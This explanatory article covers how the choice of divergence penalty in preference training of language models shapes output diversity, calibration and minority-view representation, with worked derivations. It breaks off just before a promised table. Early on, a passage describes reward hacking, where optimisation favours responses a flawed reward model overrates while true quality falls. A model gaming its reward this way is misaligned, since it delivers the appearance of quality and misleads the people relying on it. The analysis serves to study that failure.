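# How the choice of divergence penalty affects diversity, calibration and minority views in preference-tuned language models

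## What does preference training change, and what can it lose?

Preference training is a late stage in building a language model. Developers ask people, or another model, to choose the better of two answers, then adjust the model to produce more answers of the chosen kind. The training objective also includes a penalty that grows as the model moves away from the version that existed before this stage. The penalty is based on a divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Most developers use the reverse Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. Critics blame it for models that tell the same story on every request, sound surer than they should, or drop minority opinions. Whether another divergence would do better depends on what the penalty does, what else changes during training, and which of these problems one wants to fix.

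### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model assigns probabilities to continuations of a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For a prompt x, the model therefore defines a distribution π(y | x) over responses y, and asking the same question twice draws two samples from it. Complaints that a model's responses are too narrow are about the shape of this distribution, which can't be seen from a single response.

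Training on large amounts of web text produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) prompts two models with "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The base version of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B continued with George W. Bush, then moved on to the governor of Florida and calendar facts about 2009. Tülu 3 405B, an assistant from the Allen Institute for AI, gave a two-sentence answer. Part of that change comes from supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model on prompts paired with good responses, using the same next-token loss as in the earlier web-text training. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose 2022 recipe became standard, used about 10,000 such examples.

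People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write a good one. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives a real comparison from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on many models. Two models were asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered Jacob Zuma. GPT-4 answered Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change, and the rater preferred its answer. The label records only that choice, not how much the correct name, the greater length and the hedge each contributed to it.

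To turn choices into a number that training can maximise, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each response has a hidden reward r, and the chance that a rater prefers the winner y_w to the loser y_l is

P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

When two responses have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being chosen. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it an 88% chance. Developers fit a reward model, typically a language model that outputs a single number instead of word predictions, to make the observed choices as likely as possible. Adding a constant to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged because they depend only on the differences between rewards.

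Under this assumption, the fitted reward doesn't capture why raters disagree, and disagreement is common. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, cite two early projects in which annotators agreed with one another 68% and 72% of the time. Suppose four raters in five prefer response A to response B. The fitted reward gap is ln 4, about 1.4, whether the population contains two settled camps or everyone wavers between the two answers. Later training therefore can't distinguish a minority's firm view from noise.

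### Why the objective contains a penalty

The last stage of the classic pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), adjusts the model to

maximise E_{y∼π}[r(x, y)] − β · D(π, π_ref), averaged over prompts x.

Here π is the policy, the reinforcement learning term for the model being trained. The reference model π_ref is the model before preference training, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The divergence D measures how far the policy has drifted from the reference model. The penalty strength β sets how heavily that drift is penalized, so the reward dominates when β is small. In practice, an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) samples responses, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely in small steps.

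One reason not to simply maximise the reward is that the reward model is fitted to a limited set of comparisons, and optimisation favours responses that the reward model overrates. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example in which a model produces three responses with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and their true acceptabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward puts 60% of its weight on acceptability and 40% on an irrelevant feature, and the rare response has enough of that feature to score highest. The error doesn't show up in ordinary samples, because the reward ranks the two common responses correctly. But the best policy under a reverse KL penalty multiplies each starting probability by exp(r/β) and rescales, so the rare response overtakes the best one once its lead in reward exceeds about 3.2β, and if β is low enough,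 the model usually gives the worst response.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the familiar course of this failure at full scale, across several training methods. The reward score keeps rising while actual quality levels off and then falls. An imperfect reward does not always cause this decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a learned reward equal to the true reward plus a constant. The constant makes every score wrong but leaves the rankings correct, so selecting the highest-scoring samples does no harm. The damage depends on whether the errors favour responses that optimisation can reach.

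Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, even a perfect reward would produce a deterministic optimum, with all of the probability on one response (or a few exact ties). The objective is then just an average of rewards, and any probability placed on a response below the best one lowers that average. A model trained this way to write poems would have one poem per prompt. Korbak and colleagues concede that a user may want only the best output in translation or summarisation, but argue that a full distribution also carries information about the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often a poor one. The consequence is more serious for contested questions, because the deterministic policy ignores minority preferences altogether, as Raheja and Pochhi (2026) observe in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*.

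The penalty is thus meant both to keep the policy among responses where the reward is trustworthy and to preserve some of the reference model's spread. There is no obvious reason to expect one divergence to be best for both.

### Direct preference optimization and verifiable rewards

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which dates from May 2023, pursues the same objective without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. It rests on a piece of algebra. Under a reverse KL penalty, the reward for which a given policy is optimal equals β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that is the same for every response to the prompt. That term cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, where only differences count. What remains is a loss that developers can compute directly on preference pairs:

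−log σ( β log[π(y_w | x)/π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log[π(y_l | x)/π_ref(y_l | x)] ).

Minimising the DPO loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, each measured against the reference model. Lambert notes that both probabilities often fall, the rejected one further, and that it is unclear which responses gain the lost probability. The KL penalty is also less direct than in RLHF. Raheja and Pochhi point out that the KL constraint holds at the exact optimum but does not actively restrain the model during training.

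Much recent evidence comes from a different method, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checking program replaces the reward model. If the prompt asks for the sum of the primes below 20, a response receives a reward of 1 when its final answer is 77 and 0 otherwise. Code is rewarded for passing tests. Lambert reports that many recipes of this type drop the KL penalty because runs have grown longer, the rewards are harder to exploit, and developers want the model to explore further. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) describes a reinforcement learning stage with no KL penalty in the open Olmo 3 models. If output narrows during such a stage, the divergence penalty cannot be the cause. Results from mathematics also need care when applied to chat, because a request for a story, unlike a sum, has no single right answer.

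### Measuring how far the policy has moved

The KL divergence is an average log ratio between two distributions, and its value depends on which of them supplies the average:

- reverse KL: KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log[π(y)/π_ref(y)]
- forward KL: KL(π_ref ‖ π) = Σ π_ref(y) log[π_ref(y)/π(y)]

Take a prompt with three possible responses, A, B and C. The reference model gives them probabilities 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20. After training, the policy gives them 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. With natural logarithms,

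reverse KL = 0.90 ln(0.90/0.50) + 0.09 ln(0.09/0.30) + 0.01 ln(0.01/0.20) = 0.529 − 0.108 − 0.030 = 0.39

forward KL = 0.50 ln(0.50/0.90) + 0.30 ln(0.30/0.09) + 0.20 ln(0.20/0.01) = −0.294 + 0.361 + 0.599 = 0.67

Response C, whose probability fell from 0.20 to 0.01, accounts for most of the forward KL but very little of the reverse KL. This is because forward KL weights each response by its old probability, while reverse KL uses the new one. Reverse KL is therefore called "mode-seeking" and forward KL "mass-covering". Developers can estimate reverse KL from responses that the policy already generates during training, whereas forward KL is by definition an average over samples from the reference model.

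Both belong to a larger family, the f-divergences. Write u = π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x) for the factor by which training has changed a response's probability. Any convex function f with f(1) = 0 then defines a divergence

D_f(π, π_ref) = E_{y∼π_ref}[f(u)].

The functions below come from *Beyond Reverse KL* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023). The paper's extension of DPO to other divergences covers every row except chi-squared, because the derivation excludes functions whose slope f′ is defined at u = 0. The last column applies each function to the three-response example.

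| Divergence | f(u) | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | 0.39 |
| α-divergence (0 < α < 1) | (u^(1−α) − (1−α)u − α) / (α(α−1)) | 0.48 at α = 0.5 |
| Forward KL | −log u | 0.67 |
| Jensen-Shannon | u log u − (u+1) log((u+1)/2) | 0.22 |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)² | 0.65 |

The α-divergences range from reverse KL, as α approaches 0, to forward KL, as α approaches 1. Jensen-Shannon compares each distribution with the average of the two and has a fixed upper bound. Chi-squared grows with the square of u, so it rises steeply when training makes a response many times more likely.

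The values are not on the same scale. The same change in the policy measures 0.22 under one divergence and 0.67 under another, so a β of 0.1 constrains the policy more in some rows than in others. An experiment that changes the divergence but keeps β fixed therefore also changes the strength of the penalty.

### Diversity, calibration and representation

Researchers use "diversity" to mean several properties, some of which are desirable only in some settings. In *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin*, Dhingra (2026) treats the value of variation as dependent on the task. Variation means error on a factual question but is what users want in creative writing, and when a model represents a population, uniform answers leave out some people's views. Three possible losses need to be considered separately.

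Diversity, in the narrow sense, is how much a model's responses to the same prompt differ. If a parent asks for a bedtime story on ten evenings and gets the same one about a lonely lighthouse keeper each time, the model has lost diversity, even if the story is good.

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. A model that assigns 99% confidence to its answers but gets only 70% of them right is poorly calibrated. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) points out that a model is perfectly calibrated if it assigns 70% confidence to every answer and gets 70% right. However, its confidence gives no indication of which answers to trust.

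Representation concerns whose views appear in a model's responses. Suppose 20% of a population opposes a policy, but a model asked about it 1,000 times never does. Proportional representation would have meant about 200 opposing answers. Opposing answers are harder to count when a single response presents both positions. Dhingra distinguishes variation between responses from pluralism within one response, and finds that current models tend towards pluralism within one response. A balanced answer may be enough for a reader who wants an overview, but 1,000 of them would misrepresent the population to a researcher simulating survey respondents, because few real respondents answer that way.

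Diversity, calibration and the representation of minority views can change independently. A thousand essays that argue for the majority position in different ways would score well on diversity but leave out the minority view. If one in five people oppose a policy and the rest support it, a model that answers "oppose" one time in five and "support" otherwise matches the population exactly, even though it gives only two different answers. Neither result would show how often the model is right about a date or a drug dose.

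### How researchers measure them

The most direct measure of diversity is entropy, H(π) = −Σ π(y) log π(y), which is zero when one response has all the probability. In the three-response example, entropy falls from 1.03 under the reference model to 0.36 under the policy. An even three-way split would give 1.10. Summing over every possible paragraph is infeasible, so researchers estimate entropy from samples. The entropy of whole responses tends to rise with length, so a model that writes long responses can seem more diverse than it is.

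Other measures compare sampled texts with one another. Self-BLEU is based on BLEU, a machine translation score that counts short word sequences shared between texts. It scores each response against the rest of the batch and averages the results, so a high value means the responses repeat much of the same wording. Embedding distance compares meaning. A separate model converts each response into a vector, and the measure is the average cosine distance between pairs, which is near 0 when the responses have nearly the same meaning.

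The choice of diversity measure can reverse a conclusion. Karouzos and colleagues drew 16 responses per prompt from versions of Olmo 3 at successive stages of training. On creative-writing prompts, a normalised count of distinct word sequences rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final reasoning model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. The stories had become more alike even though their wording was more varied. An automated judge preferred the trained model's stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time, so a quality score would not have revealed this loss of diversity.

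For calibration the standard figure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps in proportion to group size:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m|/N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

where B_m is a group and N the number of answers. Imagine 100 questions. On 60 of them the model is 95% confident and gets 45 right, an accuracy of 75%. On the other 40 it is 60% confident and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The gaps are 0.20 and 0, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.20 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.12.

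ECE depends on where the group boundaries fall, and a model can get a perfect score with uninformative confidences. If the model in the example gave every answer 69% confidence, which is its overall accuracy, its ECE would drop to zero even though its confidence no longer separated easy questions from hard ones. The Brier score avoids this problem by taking the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better. The original model scores 0.233 and the flat 69% scores 0.214. Confidences of 75% and 60%, which match the accuracy in each group, score 0.209, better than the flat 69% although both have an ECE of zero.

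Both scores need a confidence figure, and there is more than one way to get one from a language model. Token-probability confidence is the probability the model assigns to the answer's tokens. Verbalised confidence is what the model writes when someone asks how sure it is, such as "I am 80% sure". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense stress that either can be well calibrated while the other is not, and that users normally see only the words. The distinction matters for any claim about divergences because the penalty acts on token probabilities. Preference training will make a statement like "I am 80% sure" more or less common depending on whether raters liked it, as it does with any other output.

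Evidence on the newest commercial systems is thin. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked public reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. OpenAI's GPT-4 report had included some, but reports for later releases did not.

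## Why is reverse KL called mode-seeking and forward KL mass-covering?

The two labels come from variational inference, a branch of statistics that approximates a complicated probability distribution p with a simpler one, q. Usually p is a posterior, the distribution over unknown quantities given the data. *Variational Inference* (Blei, Kucukelbir and McAuliffe, 2016) gives the example of sorting n data points into K clusters, where computing the posterior exactly takes on the order of K^n steps. Variational inference instead searches a family of simpler distributions, such as Gaussians, for the q closest to p.

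The q closest to p is usually defined as the one with the smallest reverse KL, KL(q ‖ p). This choice is largely practical, because forward KL is an average over p, the distribution that is too hard to compute, whereas reverse KL is an average over q and needs p only up to a constant factor. In preference training, q corresponds to the policy and p to the reference model.

### What each direction penalises

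A mode is a peak of a distribution. For a language model, it might be a group of similar responses that together have a high probability. For continuous quantities, the two KL formulas use integrals instead of sums.

In the three-response example, the response that lost most of its probability dominated the forward KL and added very little to the reverse KL. The opposite happens where q puts much more probability than p. If p puts 0.01% of its probability in some region and q puts 10% there, the region adds 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.0001) = 0.69 to the reverse KL and almost nothing to the forward KL.

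The asymmetry is sharpest when q assigns zero probability to part of p, which makes the forward KL infinite. If that part held 10% of p's probability and q is otherwise p rescaled to sum to one, the reverse KL is only −ln 0.9, or about 0.11. Minka (2005), in *Divergence measures and message passing*, calls reverse KL "zero-forcing" because q must be zero wherever p is zero. Such a fit avoids false positives (values that q allows and p rules out) but may exclude parts of p. A forward KL fit avoids false negatives, so it must put some probability everywhere that p does.

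None of this means that reverse KL penalises spread as such. The University of Edinburgh's *Variational objectives and KL Divergence*, a set of course notes, splits it into two terms:

KL(q ‖ p) = −E_q[log p(x)] − H(q).

The second term is the negative of the entropy of q, so minimising the expression pushes entropy up. The first term stops q from spreading into places where p is small. *Variational Refinement for Importance Sampling Using the Forward Kullback-Leibler Divergence* (2021) attributes the thin tails of reverse KL fits to a penalty on entropy, but that gets the sign wrong. A reverse KL fit spreads as far as it can within a peak of p and stops where p becomes small.

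### One Gaussian, two peaks

Let p be an equal mixture of two Gaussians with variance 1, centred at −3 and +3. Let q be a single Gaussian whose mean and variance are free.

Minimising forward KL over Gaussians gives the q with the same mean and variance as p, which is called moment matching. The Edinburgh notes prove this by setting the derivative of the divergence to zero, which for Gaussians means that the averages of x and x² must be the same under p and q. The mean of p is 0 and its variance is 10, made up of 1 from the spread within each peak and 9 from the squared distance of the peaks from the centre. The best q is therefore centred in the valley between the peaks. It puts about 25% of its probability between −1 and +1, where p has about 2%.

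Minimising reverse KL gives a Gaussian very close to one of the peaks. If q is a Gaussian with mean 3 and variance 1, its density around +3 is almost exactly twice that of p, so log(q/p) is close to ln 2 nearly everywhere that q has appreciable probability, and the reverse KL is about 0.69. The best Gaussian centred at 0, which covers both peaks, has a variance of about 7.5 and a higher reverse KL of 0.84.

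| q | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 3, variance 1 (one peak) | 0.69 | 8.31 |
| Mean 0, variance 10 (both peaks) | 0.94 | 0.46 |

Which fit is better depends on how it will be used. Samples from the one-peak q are all plausible under p, but they leave out half the possibilities. The broad q covers both peaks but also produces many values that p almost never does. In a language model, the one-peak fit would correspond to always giving the same one of two good answers, and the broad fit to often giving a garbled mixture of both.

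By symmetry, reverse KL is equally low at −3 and +3, and an optimiser will end up at whichever peak is nearer its starting point. If the peaks are unequal, reverse KL is lower at the larger one. *CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, gives the general rule that when the components of a mixture do not overlap, the reverse KL from one component to the whole mixture is −log of that component's weight. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, reverse KL is 0.11 for the large component and 2.30 for the small one. Minka adds that "large" refers to total probability, so a low, wide peak can give a lower reverse KL than a tall, narrow one. The 0.11 is a small penalty for leaving out the other 10%, so *CoDMD* slightly overstates the case when it concludes that reverse KL never penalises the absence of the other components. The penalty is the same wherever the missing component lies.

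### Understated variance

Reverse KL also makes approximations too narrow when p has only one peak. Blei and colleagues illustrate this with two correlated quantities whose joint distribution is a long, thin ellipse. Their q treats the quantities as independent, a common simplification called the mean-field approximation, so it cannot tilt to follow the ellipse. To match the full range of each quantity, q would have to expand into the corners where p has little probability, which reverse KL penalizes heavily.

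If each quantity has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, the best reverse KL fit gives each a variance of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19, which is the variance one quantity would have if the other were already known. A 95% interval for the first quantity computed from q would contain only about 61% of the probability under p. Blei and colleagues note that understated variance may be acceptable for some tasks, and that several studies found it does not necessarily reduce predictive accuracy.

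Forward KL gets each variance right in this example but overstates the joint uncertainty. *Variational Inference for Uncertainty Quantification* (Margossian, Pillaud-Vivien and Saul, 2024) measures joint uncertainty by the determinant of the covariance matrix, which for Gaussians increases with entropy. The true value here is 0.19. The forward KL fit has a value of 1, because it ignores the correlation, and the reverse KL fit has 0.036. The paper proves that an approximation that treats correlated quantities as independent can match the separate variances or the joint uncertainty but not both, whichever divergence is used.

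### Between the two directions

Minka illustrates how the α-divergences change from reverse to forward KL as α rises from 0 to 1. In a version of the divergence where q need not sum to one, leaving out a value x adds p(x)/(1 − α) to the divergence. Leaving out a mode with 10% of the probability adds 0.10 at α = 0, 0.20 at α = 0.5 and 1.0 at α = 0.9, and the amount tends to infinity as α approaches 1. Fits with α between 0 and 1 can therefore cover several modes but still ignore one that is far from the rest.

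Minka also gives an example without Gaussians. A variable x is 1 with probability 3/4 and 0 with probability 1/4, and a second variable y always equals x. The approximation q must treat x and y as independent. Forward KL preserves the 1/4 probability that x = 0, but it gives 3/8 of the total probability to impossible combinations in which x and y differ. Reverse KL puts all the probability on x = y = 1, so merely adding a redundant copy of x raises the probability that x = 1 from 75% to 100%.

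Under Minka's formula, the fitted probability of x = 0 is zero for every α up to 0.5, then 3.6% at α = 0.6, 16% at 0.75 and the correct 25% at 1. A small step away from reverse KL can therefore have no effect.

Margossian and colleagues prove that when p and q are Gaussian and q treats the quantities as independent, the fitted variances never fall as α rises from 0 to 1. They also prove that some α in between matches the joint uncertainty of p exactly. In the example with correlation 0.9, that fit gives each quantity a variance of 0.44. This α depends on the correlations in p, so no single setting is best for every problem.

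### When the direction matters

In all of these examples, q belongs to a family that cannot represent p, because one Gaussian cannot have two peaks and independent variables cannot be correlated. If the family does contain p, both KL divergences reach their minimum of zero at q = p, so the direction makes no difference to the best fit. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows this by fitting a two-peaked distribution twice. When q is a single Gaussian, reverse KL concentrates on one peak and forward KL spreads over both, but when q has a separate adjustable probability for each value, both directions recover both peaks.

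A language model is much closer to the flexible case. Its output layer can express practically any distribution over the next token, so it can give two very different answers half the time each. It is not perfectly flexible, because the same weights must handle every prompt. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the ideal distribution may lie outside what a given network can represent. Go, Korbak and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Language Models with Preferences through f-divergence Minimization*, add that divergences with the same optimum can still differ in how easily gradient descent finds it. They fitted language models to explicitly defined distributions, and the differences between divergences persisted from 127 million to 1.5 billion parameters.

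Training can also lose modes that the family can express. *A theoretical perspective on mode collapse in variational inference* (Soletskyi, Gabrié and Loureiro, 2024) analyses gradient training on the usual reverse KL objective when p is a mixture of Gaussians. Modes can be lost through mean alignment, where components of q line up with one another, or through vanishing weight, where the weight of one component shrinks away. Training on reverse KL can therefore drop modes even when the optimum keeps them, though how much variety language models lose in this way is an empirical question.

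The effect of each divergence also depends on where the policy starts. Reinforcement learning, which uses reverse KL, can preserve a model's old knowledge better than supervised fine-tuning, even though supervised fine-tuning minimises the mass-covering forward KL to its training data. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that forward KL stretches the policy over the new data and pulls probability away from an old mode. Reverse KL can instead move a newer mode towards the target and leave the old one where it was.

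The mode-seeking and mass-covering labels also apply only when the divergence is measured against the distribution that q is meant to approximate. In variational inference, that distribution is p. Preference training does not meet this condition, because it penalizes divergence from the reference model but does not aim to reproduce it. If it did, the reward would be unnecessary. With the reward set to zero, reverse and forward KL penalties have the same best policy, which is the reference model with all of its variety. Any narrowing at the optimum therefore comes from how the reward and the penalty combine.

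For reverse KL, Korbak and colleagues show that the combination is itself a variational inference problem. Up to a constant,

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β KL(π ‖ π\*),

where π\* is the target distribution, the reference model reweighted by the reward. Two reverse KLs appear here, and the mode-seeking argument applies only to the one on the right. A network that cannot represent π\* may drop some of the modes of π\*. But if the reward has already left π\* with a single peak, a perfect fit will have a single peak too, and no mode-seeking is needed to explain it.

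The forward KL penalty has no such counterpart. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, in general, the gradient of the penalised objective does not match the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed distribution. Replacing the reverse KL penalty with a forward one therefore does not turn preference training into a mass-covering fit. That would require training on samples from π\*, which are hard to obtain. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning only on high-reward responses can be seen as an approximation.

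A forward KL penalty becomes infinite if the policy gives zero probability to a response that the reference model could give, but this only keeps the probability above zero. In the earlier three-response example, response C fell from 20% to 1%, and the forward KL for the whole change was 0.67. At β = 0.1 the penalty is 0.067, so the change would improve the training objective if it raised average reward by more than that. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater would prefer the higher-reward of two answers 52% of the time if their rewards differed by 0.067.

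## What output distribution does each penalty aim for?

For a fixed prompt, the target distribution is the one that maximises average reward minus β times the penalty, and we can derive it for each penalty using calculus. Training may not reach the target, because developers stop early or the network cannot represent it exactly. But if the target is narrow, better optimisation will only bring the model closer to it.

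### The reverse KL target

To find the maximum, differentiate the objective with respect to the probability of each response, using a Lagrange multiplier λ to keep the probabilities summing to one. With a reverse KL penalty, every response y must satisfy

r(y) − β( log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1 ) = λ.

The left side is what the objective gains per unit of extra probability on y. It has to be the same for every response, because otherwise moving probability from a response with a lower gain to one with a higher gain would improve the objective. Solving for π(y) gives

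π\*(y) = (1/Z) · π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Physicists know this as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces its use in earlier reinforcement learning and remarks that work on fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

Z cancels when one compares two responses:

π\*(y₁)/π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp( (r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β ).

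The odds therefore grow exponentially with the reward gap. GX-Chen and colleagues take a gap of 0.1 and a β of 0.001, which they describe as commonly used. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the better one is e^100, or about 10^43, times as likely as the other under the target distribution. Only the ratio r/β matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. A β from a mathematics run with rewards of 0 and 1 therefore can't be compared with a β from a chat run without knowing the scale of the chat rewards.

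Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule. The reference model is the prior, exp(r/β) is the likelihood, and the target is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β = 1, the target is the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Suppose the reference model gives three replies probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and their chances of being inoffensive are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. Multiplying each reply's two numbers and rescaling the products to sum to 1 gives target probabilities of about 0.73, 0.24 and 0.03.

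A small β has the effect of counting the same evidence many times. At β = 0.1, the likelihoods are raised to the tenth power, as if ten independent judges had each found the text inoffensive, and the first reply now gets 99.8% of the probability.

The earlier identity that makes this training a case of variational inference follows from putting the reward inside the logarithm:

E_π[r] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = −β Σ π(y) log[ π(y) / (π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)) ] = −β KL(π ‖ π\*) + β log Z.

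The last term does not depend on the policy. Korbak and colleagues use the Bayesian reading to separate choosing a target distribution from approximating it. Either step can go wrong without the other. For example, a developer who wants a model never to curse could take the reference model's distribution, remove every response with a curse word, and rescale the rest. This target is as varied as the reference model on the responses it allows. If a model trained towards it still kept producing the same story, the approximation would be at fault.

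### From shares of raters to shares of output

When the reward comes from human comparisons, the target can be written in terms of how many people prefer each response. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derive the result for two responses, y and y′. If a share p of raters prefers y and the reward model fits that share exactly, the Bradley-Terry model makes exp(r(y)) proportional to p and exp(r(y′)) proportional to 1 − p. Substituting both into the reverse KL target gives

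π\*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · p^(1/β) and π\*(y′) ∝ π_ref(y′) · (1 − p)^(1/β).

Slocum and colleagues put typical values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, which means raising the raters' shares to a power (1/β) between 10 and 100. If raters split 80/20 between two answers, the reference model gives each answer equally often, and β = 0.1, the odds in favor of the majority's answer are 4^10, or about a million to 1. The model would give the minority's answer about 0.0001% of the time.

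We would get the same odds by polling ten random raters and keeping the result only if all ten agreed. Ten raters drawn from an 80/20 population are about a million times more likely to agree on the majority's answer than on the minority's. At β = 1, the equivalent poll has one rater, so the model reproduces the 80/20 split.

The result extends to more than two responses if the rewards also predict how often raters would choose each one first. Slocum and colleagues imagine a survey on how best to reduce income inequality, in which 55% choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. If the reference model gives all four answers equal probability and β = 0.1, the reverse KL target puts 99.996% of the probability on the minimum wage and 0.004% on the other three answers combined, which 45% of people chose.

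Slocum and colleagues also apply the result to synonyms. They argue that even if a rater has no strong preference between two words, the optimal policy will use one of them nearly all the time. If the rater is exactly indifferent, though, both words get the same reward and the target keeps the reference model's odds. But even a slight preference can have a large effect. A 55/45 split becomes 88/12 at β = 0.1, and at β = 0.01 the less popular word appears about once in 500 million responses.

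Slocum and colleagues attribute this loss of diversity to the KL penalty. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead argues that the other half of the objective, maximising expected reward, creates the pressure to collapse and that the KL penalty only opposes it. The formula supports the second account, because a stronger penalty lowers the exponent 1/β and gives the minority view more probability.

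Still, raising β to 1 has a drawback that helps explain Slocum and colleagues' complaint. Because the fitted reward does not record why raters disagree, the extra variety includes plain mistakes. Suppose 80% of raters reject one of two responses because it is wrong. If the reference model gives the two equally often, a model trained at β = 1 will still give the wrong one 20% of the time. The same coefficient controls both how sharply the model follows the majority and how closely it stays to the reference model.

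### The forward KL target

With a forward KL penalty, the condition for the maximum becomes

r(y) + β π_ref(y)/π(y) = λ, so π\*(y) = β π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y)).

The probabilities are positive only if λ exceeds the highest reward, as *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) points out in its derivation. Because λ appears in every denominator, one has to search for the value that makes the probabilities sum to one. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) therefore calls the solution implicit. Reverse KL requires no such search, since one can compute all the unscaled probabilities and divide them by their sum.

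There is a simple way to interpret λ. Multiplying the condition by π\*(y) and summing over responses shows that λ equals the average reward under the target, r̄, plus β. The change in each response's probability is therefore

π\*(y)/π_ref(y) = β / (β + r̄ − r(y)).

Under forward KL, a response with exactly average reward keeps its old probability, one with reward β below average keeps half of it, and one 9β below average keeps a tenth. Reverse KL also leaves a response's probability unchanged at a certain reward level, but a response 9β below that level keeps about 1/8,100 of its old probability.

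Under forward KL, a response's probability therefore falls in inverse proportion to the reward gap, whereas under reverse KL it falls exponentially. In GX-Chen and colleagues' example, with a gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, the odds against the worse response are 200 to 1 under forward KL and 10^43 to 1 under reverse KL. In the survey on inequality, the forward KL target at β = 0.1 gives about 94% of the output to the answer with 55% support, and about 2.4%, 1.9% and 1.4% to the other three.

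### The general rule

Both derivations are cases of a single rule. With u(y) = π(y)/π_ref(y) and an f-divergence penalty, the condition is

r(y) − β f′(u(y)) = λ, so π\*(y) = π_ref(y) · (f′)⁻¹( (r(y) − λ)/β ).

Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, state this result for every f whose derivative is invertible and undefined at zero, provided that the reference model gives every response some probability. Wang and colleagues first write the target with a normalising constant outside the inverse function, which is correct for reverse KL but not for the other divergences. Before deriving their loss, they move the constant inside the function, where the other divergences require it.

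Because f is convex, f′ and its inverse are both non-decreasing. For a given prompt, the factor by which training changes a response's probability therefore depends only on the response's reward, and never falls as the reward rises. The formula does not separately account for whether the response is unusual, expresses a minority view, or resembles many others.

Two responses with equal rewards therefore keep the relative odds they had under the reference model. Suppose the reference model answers a mathematics problem with a correct algebraic solution 30% of the time, a correct geometric one 1% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. A checking program gives both solutions a reward of 1. Under reverse KL, forward KL or any of the other divergences in the example below, the algebraic solution is still 30 times as likely as the geometric one after training, whatever the value of β. If the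 wrong answers disappear, about 97% of responses are algebraic and 3% are geometric.

GX-Chen and colleagues make this point for both KLs. It means that changing the divergence will not make the geometric solution more common relative to the algebraic one, and that exact optimisation would not have removed the geometric solution. To raise its share, one has to change something else, and their method, MARA, changes the reward.

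The rule about equal rewards requires f to be strictly convex. Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, is an f-divergence whose f is not strictly convex. Under that penalty, probability taken from the wrong answers could go to the two correct solutions in any proportion without changing the objective, so keeping the old odds between them would be only one of many optima.

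### An 80/20 disagreement under five penalties

The general rule makes it possible to compare penalties on a single case. Take two responses that the reference model finds equally likely, and suppose that 80% of raters prefer the first. The reward gap is ln 4, or 1.386. Subtracting the condition for one response from the condition for the other removes λ:

f′(u_majority) − f′(u_minority) = 1.386/β, with u_majority + u_minority = 2.

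At β = 0.1, the difference in f′ has to be 13.86. For forward KL, where f′(u) = −1/u, the solution is u_majority = 1.930 and u_minority = 0.070, so the minority response's probability falls from 50% to 3.5% (half of 0.070). The table gives results for the other penalties, using the derivatives Wang and colleagues list.

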